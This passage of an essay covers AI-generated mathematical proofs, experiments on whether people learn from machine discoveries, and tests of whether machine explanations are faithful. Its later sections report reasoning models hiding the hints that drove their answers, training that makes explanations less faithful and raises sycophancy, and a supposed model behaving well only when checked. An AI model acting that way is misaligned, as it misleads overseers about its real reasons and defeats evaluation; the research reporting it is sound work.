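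GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured this formula, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. Guevara and colleagues report that they then checked it by hand, using a standard method equivalent to adding up all the interactions. The formula also satisfied several conditions that any such amplitude must meet, including a theorem by Steven Weinberg about what happens as one gluon's energy falls to zero. Two of the five people who wrote the paper work at OpenAI, but the proof is short enough for any specialist to check.

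The formula is a real compression because it replaces an endless series of growing sums with one line. However, some of the simplification comes from looking only at the smaller region. Guevara and colleagues say that an even simpler formula may exist, and that physicists don't yet understand what role these amplitudes play in the theory. The configurations require either complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no particle collider could test the formula directly.

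### An idea that mathematicians could restate

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are an example, and so are the numbers from 51 to 100. In 1935 Paul Erdős studied the size of such sets by adding up 1/(a log a) over all members a, where log is the natural logarithm. For the primes, the sum is about 1.637. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier result, by Jared Lichtman, had lowered the upper bound to about 1.399.

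Nautilus reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to prove this conjecture, number 1196 in an online collection of Erdős's problems. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof in a single run without human guidance. Price, Lichtman, Tao and five others then developed the proof's idea into a general method.

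The idea is to walk from a number down through its divisors at random. From 12, for instance, the walk can divide by 2, 3 or 4, the prime powers that divide 12. The chance of each is log p/log 12, where p is the prime involved. This gives a 28% chance of moving to 6, 44% to 4 and 28% to 3. The walk continues in the same way until it reaches 1.

Every number on a walk divides all the numbers before it, so a walk can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of passing through each member therefore add up to no more than 1. Alexeev and colleagues arrange the walks so that the chance of passing through a number n is almost exactly 1/(n log n). Erdős's sum adds up 1/(n log n) over the members of the set, so it can't be much more than 1.

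Earlier mathematicians had, in effect, used a walk that always divides by the largest prime factor. That walk suits a slightly different kind of set, for which the conjectured limit is wrong by a factor of about 1.78. In hindsight, this helps explain why a different walk was needed, but nobody seems to have tried the new one in the 90 years since Erdős's paper.

Mathematicians quickly put the idea to use. Alexeev and colleagues used it to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and a corrected version of one by William Banks and Greg Martin, and to give a shorter proof of a theorem that Lichtman had already proved. Others applied it to polynomials and permutations. Mathematicians can also say where the method is likely to fail. One example is an open question of Erdős's about sets of real numbers that only approximately avoid dividing one another, where the walk has no exact divisors to follow.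 Under de Regt's criterion, this is good evidence of understanding, because they can foresee the method's consequences in cases they have not worked through.

Besides supplying the first proof, the AI systems proved the second 1966 conjecture in a similar run and helped with most of the other results. People contributed some of the key steps and wrote and reviewed the final proofs. AI systems also translated several of the proofs into Lean, including a version of the main one, so the main result has a machine check as well as an explanation that fits in a few paragraphs.

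### Hundreds of proofs at once

OpenAI soon produced proofs faster than mathematicians could study them. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a formal proof in Lean for each result. According to Scientific American, specialists who read the nearly 250 pages found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean can't detect a missing citation, but readers will find an idea harder to understand if they don't know where it came from. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve.

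In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI says it can, at least when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti while its centre shrinks and speeds up. A person can picture this vortex without following the proof. Quanta Magazine says such a breakdown shows how counterintuitive the consequences of Newton's second law are for fluids.

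On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that they form 372 families of related results. Most results took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standards. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of famous conjectures. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that one of these is the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain computing problems.

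OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results, but a company representative said it had published about half without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study had advised OpenAI on how to release the work but did not endorse the results.

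Lean would catch a sign error. Without Lean, checking depends on specialists. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which described its attempts at ten research problems, OpenAI had acknowledged in February that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A mathematician who spent one week checking each of the 722 manuscripts would need nearly 14 years.

Even a correct proof may be of little use to people who can't follow it. Mint reports that mathematicians questioned whether the solutions were clear enough for others to build on. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, though it promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the results.

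Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result on the Riemann zeta function, which concerns the distribution of primes, would instantly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, which quotes him, also reports that more than two dozen Fields medalists had warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called the release "a demonstration of power". Tao shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the change to spending a lifetime learning to survive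 in a rainforest and then discovering a huge resort next door.

### A proof that its own subject's founder can't fully follow

A month later, an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in 2008. They had proposed that quantum computers have no overwhelming speed advantage on problems without a special structure, if speed is measured by how many times a computer has to look at its input.

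They turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer queries its input T times, the probability that it outputs yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture says that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies enough between inputs, at least one bit must have a substantial effect on it. If this is true, an ordinary computer could query that bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. It would need more queries than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more, and would get nearly the right probability for most inputs.

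The low degree is essential. If 1,001 people vote at random between two options, the result is as uncertain as possible, yet each voter has only about a 2.5% chance of deciding it. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the polynomial for this majority vote has degree 1,001.

On 6 November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) says that PSI's David Turturean built the system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, and gave it the problem. The system had a complete proof by the third day and later improved it twice. The proof built on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Its key step was a new inequality, which the system proved by pairing up strings of bits.

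The proof passed Lean's check, and PSI published the code so that others could repeat it. Four computer scientists at Stanford (Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan) wrote a detailed explanation of the proof. Root.cz notes that the work had not been through ordinary peer review. *Искусственный интеллект решил 18-летнюю проблему квантовых вычислений* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, adds that independent reviewers still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture.

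Aaronson wrote that he does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. He helped to pose the question, so if he can't yet fully follow the answer, very few people can. The Stanford group, however, described the proof as combining known ideas in a new and more complicated way, according to 72news.ru (2026), which retells an article in *New Scientist*. Lovett said that it contains techniques other mathematicians can adopt. The proof may therefore be difficult in the same way as many long proofs by people.

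### Checking before understanding

Mathematicians have a good reason to accept verification first and explanation later. Someone who spends a year studying an unverified proof may discover that it is wrong. A formal proof avoids this risk, and others can use the theorem in the meantime. A proof checker such as Lean can also help readers learn. A student who thinks an assumption is unnecessary can delete it and see whether Lean still accepts the proof.

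*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) similarly argues that researchers could locate a pattern of activity inside a language model, alter it and measure the effects before anyone could say what the pattern means.

A proof does not always lead to an explanation. Within weeks of the first proof of Erdős Problem 1196, mathematicians found several more and reduced the main idea to a random walk. They have worked on the proof of the four-colour theorem for half a century, but have only shortened the list of cases that the computer must check. A proof checker treats both proofs alike because it tests whether each step is valid, not whether the steps share an idea.

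Mathematicians may also lose some of their incentive to understand a problem once it has been solved. Few build a career on explaining someone else's proof, and 372 families of results would need many people willing to explain them. Working on an open problem also has benefits that a finished proof doesn't provide. Mint notes that it can produce new techniques and reveal connections between fields.

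### Science without a proof checker

These cases provide little evidence about whether people could rely on machine-made principles in biology or chemistry before understanding them. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of the world. For example, it could verify that a ball falls ½gt² metres in t seconds if the pull of gravity is constant, but not that the pull is constant. Likewise, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations break down would not show that the flow of real water does, because the equations ignore water's molecular structure. PSI's chief executive, Matt Pines, similarly told TechCrunch that physicists must verify computed results by experiment.

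Experiments are also much slower. FunSearch could try a million programs because a computer scored each one quickly. A laboratory running one experiment each afternoon would need more than 2,700 years to run a million. An AI system for empirical science must therefore choose what to test far more carefully, or rely on a simulator that contains only the laws people already know.

Each of these mathematical problems also had a precise statement, which a proof either established or did not. A biologist looking for the cause of a disease has no such statement to give the machine, and must discover which quantities matter as part of the work.

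Mathematicians can safely use a proved theorem without knowing why it is true, because it holds in every case its statement covers. By contrast, a relation that fits experimental data may fail outside the tested conditions.

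## Experiments on whether people can learn what a machine has found

Mathematicians clearly learned something from a machine's proof about primitive sets, because they turned it into a random walk and used the idea on other problems. But they were specialists who chose the proof themselves, and nobody gave the same problems to a similar group who had not seen it. In an experiment, researchers can make that comparison by teaching some people what a machine has found, leaving others to work without it, and giving everyone the same test.

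### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had once built a device out of matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses, proposed three standards for machine learning in 1988:

- A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data.
- It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as a rule or a formula.
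- It meets the ultra-strong criterion if people who study that statement then perform better than people who studied only the data.

A neural network that predicts falling balls better after 1,000 measurements than after 100 meets the weak criterion. A symbolic regression program that prints d = ½gt² meets the strong one. It meets the ultra-strong criterion only if students who read the formula predict new falls better than students who had only the measurements.

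A machine can meet the strong criterion and still write down something people can't use. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early programs that classified chess endgames with decision trees, which are branching series of questions. The questions were about carefully chosen features of the board, but the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

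*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) applies Michie's criteria to AI systems that do science. Its most demanding test is whether scientists the system has taught can do new things. This is close to step 4 of the hopeful argument, in which people learn a machine's principles and derive further results from them.

Ai and colleagues express the ultra-strong criterion as a subtraction:

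explanatory effect = accuracy after examples and explanation − accuracy after examples alone

If people who saw only examples got 60% of new cases right and people who also saw the rule got 75%, the effect of seeing the rule would be 15 percentage points. A negative effect would mean seeing the rule made people less accurate.

### When an explanation helps and when it harms

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. They used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that returns if-then rules. In their 2018 experiment, people could not work out a relation between objects from examples alone, but could apply it correctly after reading the rule a program had learned.

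Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then asked whether such rules could also do harm. They first tested undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers on ordinary noughts and crosses. They found no consistent effect, and suspected that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations had overwhelmed the children. So they disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming one of nine territories, and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines of noughts and crosses, but the board looks different.

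A program called MIPlain learned a winning strategy for the first player. Its rules use the concept of a pair, which means two of a player's own marks in a line whose third square is empty. The researchers supplied this concept to the program and to all the human players, and translated the program's rules into English with some adjustments by hand. The experiment had three stages:

1. Each person chose a move in 15 positions. Five were winnable in one move, five in two and five in three.
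2. Everyone studied nine training positions and learned which of two moves was right. Half of them also received the program's explanation in words and pictures.
3. Each person chose a move in 15 more positions, which were rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15.

The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose scores in the first stage had been middling, with 29 in each group.

| Position | The program's rule | Clauses in the rule | Effect of the explanation |
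|---|---|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | Complete a line | 1 | No clear effect |
| Winnable in two | Make two pairs while your opponent has none | 2 | Better moves |
| Winnable in three | Make one pair, so that your opponent has to block it and leave you a position winnable in two | 7 | Worse moves |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions for a useful explanation.

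The first concerns the rule's length. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a rule by searching among possible rules, and that an explanation does harm when there are too many to search. With the four clause templates and two basic concepts in this game, each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are about 1,000 possible rules with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. They put the limit at two clauses for the online workers and four for a group of university students. People who try to learn a longer rule may remember only part of it, and they can then do worse than if they had learned none of it.

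The second condition is that the rule must save mental work. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols someone has to keep track of while applying the rule, and compare it with the work of solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The program's rule for winning in one move saves no work, because it only describes looking for a line to complete, which a player would do anyway. The rule for winning in two moves saves much more, because the player can count pairs instead of imagining every reply.

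The results fit both conditions, but this experiment was not an independent test of them, because Ai and colleagues set the limits of two and four clauses by looking at how much of the strategy the same participants could write down. The statistical evidence is stronger for harm than for benefit. If the explanations made no difference, a benefit as large as the one for two-move positions would occur by chance about 2.8% of the time, and a drop as large as the one for three-move positions about 0.5% of the time. A common correction for comparing three kinds of position requires a figure below 1.7%, which only the drop meets. A smaller test on students showed no significant effect in either direction.

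The limit on length may depend on how people are taught. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) reports that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. The learners also rediscovered strategies that divide a problem into smaller ones, and performed better with machine-learned explanations. People might therefore be able to learn a seven-clause rule in several short lessons.

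In the earlier experiments, researchers had to write templates by hand to turn a program's rules into explanations, which takes expert effort for every new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations written by language models instead. These were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples. This early result is discouraging for the hope that a general language model can serve as the AI teacher Krenn and Champion propose, but it covers only one kind of strategy and models from 2025 or before.

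### Passing a strategy from person to person

A machine's discovery becomes part of human knowledge only if people can pass it on after the machine has gone. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can do this, using a simple game with 1,155 participants. Players made ten moves through a network of linked points, and each link added or took away points from their score. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because these led to links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid immediate losses, so the researchers expected few players to find this strategy. A learning algorithm found it within minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

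Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were machines. All the players in later generations were people, and each chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' average scores but not which were machines. The learner copied that player's moves on some networks and then played new networks alone. Every network was different, so memorising the moves would not have helped.

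In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, some people in every later generation used the strategy. In the other six, it spread at first and then died out. People in the populations that started with machines scored about 405 points more than those in the populations without them in the first generation after the machines, and about 229 more in the last.

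This experiment has the control group that case reports lack, and it shows that ordinary people can keep passing on a machine's discovery without the machine. But the discovery can be stated in one sentence, and Brinkmann and colleagues designed the game so that people could learn it. In their computer simulations, machines made a lasting difference only when a strategy was hard for people to find but not too hard to pass on. The machines' advantage also disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer. Players in the experiment could see the candidates' scores, but scientists choosing between new theories have no equally clear measure.

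Brinkmann and colleagues count AlphaFold among the discoveries that people can use but have not learned.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In these experiments, the researchers could state the strategy before they taught it. Been Kim and her colleagues at Google DeepMind tried something harder. They tried to find ideas in the chess program AlphaZero that nobody had described, and teach them to some of the best players in the world. According to Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ*, a Russian summary of the excerpt from Huckins's book, Kim had found that popular methods for interpreting neural networks did not explain how they worked. She decided to pass on some of a network's knowledge instead of trying to describe all of it.

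AlphaZero represents each position internally as thousands of numbers, and it also searches ahead through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this internal representation. In practice, a direction is a list of weights, one for each number, and the weighted sum shows how strongly a position expresses the concept. They looked for new concepts in four steps:

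1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction, with as few non-zero weights as possible, whose weighted sum was higher all along the chosen continuation. If the plan was to avoid something, the sum had to be lower.
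3. They tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They tested for novelty by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its direction more accurately than patterns from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts survived.

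As a control in step 3, other student networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less than the networks trained on positions chosen for the concept, so the improvement depended on which positions the networks trained on.

Four grandmasters then replaced the student network. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in about four positions per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together.

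| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one position, the grandmaster chose the natural move, bringing a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king less safe, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

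Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this spread of gains and losses implies one of at least 0.32. The improvement would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

### What the missing control group leaves open

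No grandmaster took the second test without the teaching, or after studying AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts, so the players may have learned something more general than the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, but think players this experienced would be less susceptible than others. The second set of positions may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues divided the positions at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only about four in each set, the sets could easily differ in difficulty by chance.

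The experiment needed a control group. Schut and colleagues could have given some players random positions from AlphaZero's games, with its continuations, and compared the two groups' gains. They had already used this control on the student networks. But the comparison would have shown little with only four players, and few people in the world play at this level. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

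The test also counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it, which is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero plays far better than any person. The experiment did not measure whether people who agreed with AlphaZero on a few more positions also won more games.

### Professional Go players before and after 2017

Go players provide evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a person playing its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. Its successor AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, and no person has exceeded 3,900. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 should win about one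 game in 1,600 against it.

*Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of human players' decisions had changed little until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning appeared. The improvement after that exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

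Many other things could have changed in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the program caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues used Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the program, as a natural comparison group. The soldiers did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This counts against any explanation that would have affected all players alike, such as a general rise in standards. But soldiers may also have had less time to practise or fewer strong opponents, which could explain the difference. The comparison is still better evidence about cause than the grandmasters' scores, because it includes people who did not have the program.

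The Go studies show less about what the players learned. Human moves have matched the programs' moves more closely since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* offers copying as a possible reason. A player who memorised a program's opening moves would make better decisions without understanding them. Shin and colleagues also found that newer moves tended to be better after the programs arrived, which suggests that players were doing more than repeating old patterns. But players may have seen a program make those moves first. To distinguish copying from understanding, researchers would need to test players on positions they could not have studied, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters.

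### Doing better and saying why

People can improve at a task without being able to say what they have learned. Ai and colleagues asked participants to explain some of their moves in writing, and graded the answers. For positions winnable in three moves, none of the 86 answers described the strategy well, yet between 48% and 74% of the moves were right, depending on the group. For positions winnable in two moves, the explanations had improved the online workers' moves, but only 2 of 37 answers from workers who had seen them were good, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. Students did better, with 9 good answers out of 23 after seeing the explanations and 1 out of 9 without them.

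In Brinkmann and colleagues' game, about 30% to 50% of the people in each generation after the machines wrote that they had deliberately accepted losses, compared with almost nobody in the populations without machines. The people who wrote this had put the principle into words although they had only watched someone else's moves. Others may have understood it without mentioning it, since they knew the next generation would not read what they wrote.

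Schut and colleagues note in the 2023 version of their paper that, in the final test, some of the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. They had seen the idea and may have rejected it because it conflicted with their habits. These answers counted as failures under the scoring rule.

The researchers couldn't fully state the concepts either. Their method returns a direction and some example positions, but no description in words. They describe one concept roughly as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and warn that this may not capture its depth. They also looked for links between the new directions and familiar chess ideas such as space, which may eventually help people name the new concepts.

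According to Vzglyad, Kim concedes that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, and that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems without being able to explain the method to colleagues. A chemist who had studied thousands of a machine's choices might become good at picking promising molecules, but could not tell anyone when that skill would stop working. The skill would not extend epistemic reach, which requires reasons that people can check.

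None of these experiments applied King's test, because none taught working scientists a result from their own field and then asked them for something new. The programs that Arlt and colleagues' model wrote for photon experiments would suit such a test. Researchers could show one group of physicists the first few designs in a family, show another group the same designs and the program, and ask both to design an experiment for a related family that the model had failed to solve. The researchers could then ask the successful physicists to write down the principle they had used, and see whether colleagues who read it could solve a further case.

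## Tests of whether a machine's explanation can be trusted

In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Caruana and colleagues explained in a 2015 paper on readable medical models that patients with asthma really had died less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care.

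Scientists need to test a rule like this in three separate ways, because an explanation can pass any one of the tests and fail the others. The first test is whether the rule is faithful, meaning that it states what produced the program's answers. This rule was faithful, because the program used it to make its predictions. The second is whether the rule is true of the world. This one described the records correctly but was false as a mechanism, since asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. The third is whether a reviewer can tell if the rule is true. In this case doctors could, because the rule was short and they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

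### Pictures that ignored the network

Many early explanations of neural networks were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. People often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested them by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and checking whether the map changed.

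An explanation of a model should change when the model's weights change. Suppose the output is 3x<sub>1</sub> + 0.1x<sub>2</sub>. An explanation based on gradients gives the two weights, 3 and 0.1, and ranks the first input as more important. If someone replaces the weights with −0.4 and 1.2, the second input matters more. An explanation that still ranked the first input higher would not reflect the new weights.

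Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed in this way. Their maps hardly changed, however many layers of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided BackProp's map of a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced very similar pictures. Someone who saw a neatly outlined bird would naturally think the network had recognised the bird.

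According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only simple gradients and a method called GradCAM fully passed. Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, for example, the bird's shape remained visible after randomisation, but the map differed from the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this check the bare minimum, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports that Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found that the check's results depend on the data, so researchers should not rely on it alone to compare methods.

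### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their steps before answering, so they seem to explain their answers without any extra tool. To test whether these steps are faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful steps should mention the hint.

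Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), they found that models revealed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. That range covers most of the individual settings, but the averages across all kinds of hint were higher, at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Even at those rates, readers of the reasoning would have missed the real cause more often than not.

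In Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models, which *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also summarises, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted its score better than its size did. These figures may not be comparable with Chen's, so they do not show that models improved in the meantime. None of these figures comes from the leading models of late 2026.

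Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Helpful hints are the greater concern in science, because a system that recognised a formula from a published paper might present it as derived from the data, and a physicist would then overestimate how much the data supported it.

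Researchers can also alter a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a wrong step makes no difference, the answer did not depend on that step. One study from 2026 found that errors stopped affecting the answer when they came later than 70% to 85% of the way through, so the last part of the reasoning did not contribute to the answer.

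Ordinary training may make a model's explanations less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in which rewarding a model only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Developers who compare models only by accuracy would not notice the loss.

How much it matters if an explanation misstates the reason for a model's output depends on what people want to do with the explanation. Suppose a model recommends a catalyst because its name appeared in a paper, but the explanation cites the material's large surface area. A chemist can test whether surface area matters, and the claim may be true and useful even though it played no part in the recommendation. But the chemist could not use it to predict which catalyst the model will recommend next, or when its recommendations will be wrong.

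A newer approach starts from the network's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. Pierucci and colleagues describe natural language autoencoders, in which one program puts the activity into words and another tries to reconstruct the original activity from those words. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the words preserve. This is a much stricter test than asking whether a description sounds right. However, the wording could in principle work as a private code between the two programs and mislead a human reader.

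### Training a model to state its own rule

If models do not reliably explain their answers, developers may be able to train them to. *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), proposes training language models for self-consistency, which means scoring groups of related answers together instead of one at a time. If a factor was decisive according to a model's reasoning, a developer can change that factor, check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies, and use the result to train the model.

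One of their examples is the network that predicts orbits accurately without having learned a usable law of gravity. They suggest the following procedure for such cases:

1. Train a model to predict planets' positions, and confirm that it works on orbits it has not seen.
2. Ask it for the rule it follows, as a formula or a short program.
3. Run the rule on a set of orbits, and compare the results with the model's own predictions.
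4. Give the rule a score of 0 for each match and −1 for each mismatch, and train the model to raise the total.

A rule that reproduced 88 of 100 predictions would score −12. The rule must also be simpler than the model, since otherwise a copy of the model would get a perfect score.

A high score would be good evidence that people could use the rule to anticipate the model's predictions. It would not show that the rule is true, because a model that fits ellipses could output Kepler's laws and score perfectly without any information about forces. It also would not quite prove that the network uses that rule to compute its answers, because different calculations can give the same results on every orbit in the test.

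Pres and colleagues present this as a proposal and report no experiment on scientific data. They expect it to help only where a compact mechanism exists. They also discuss several risks. A model might become consistent by giving bland answers that never conflict, so they propose combining the new score with ordinary training for accuracy and helpfulness. Consistency training has already increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, in some deliberately constructed models. And if people judge whether an explanation matches the behaviour, the model may learn to write explanations that merely persuade them.

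Another objection is that a model trained to describe itself in every context may develop a stable picture of itself as a system that people test and deploy. It could use that picture to behave well only when someone is checking. Pres and colleagues do not find this objection decisive, because they think a model that reliably describes its own behaviour would be easier to oversee.

### When several mechanisms fit equally well

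Even a perfectly faithful rule may be only one of many that fit the data. In an invented example with four greenhouses, the sunnier ones are also warmer.

| Greenhouse | Light (hours a day) | Temperature (°C) | Growth (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 18 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 12 | 22 | 24 |

Three formulas give the growth exactly: twice the hours of light, twice the number of degrees above 10, and the hours of light plus the degrees above 10. In the first, only light affects growth; in the second, only temperature; in the third, both. No amount of data from greenhouses like these could show which is right, and a machine that reported one formula with a perfect fit would give no sign that the others existed.

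The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. Real data rarely produce exact ties, but near ties are common. Breiman pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and that many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the best one's. Each would identify a different set of variables as important. Compression theory leads to the same conclusion, since one set of data can have several short descriptions.

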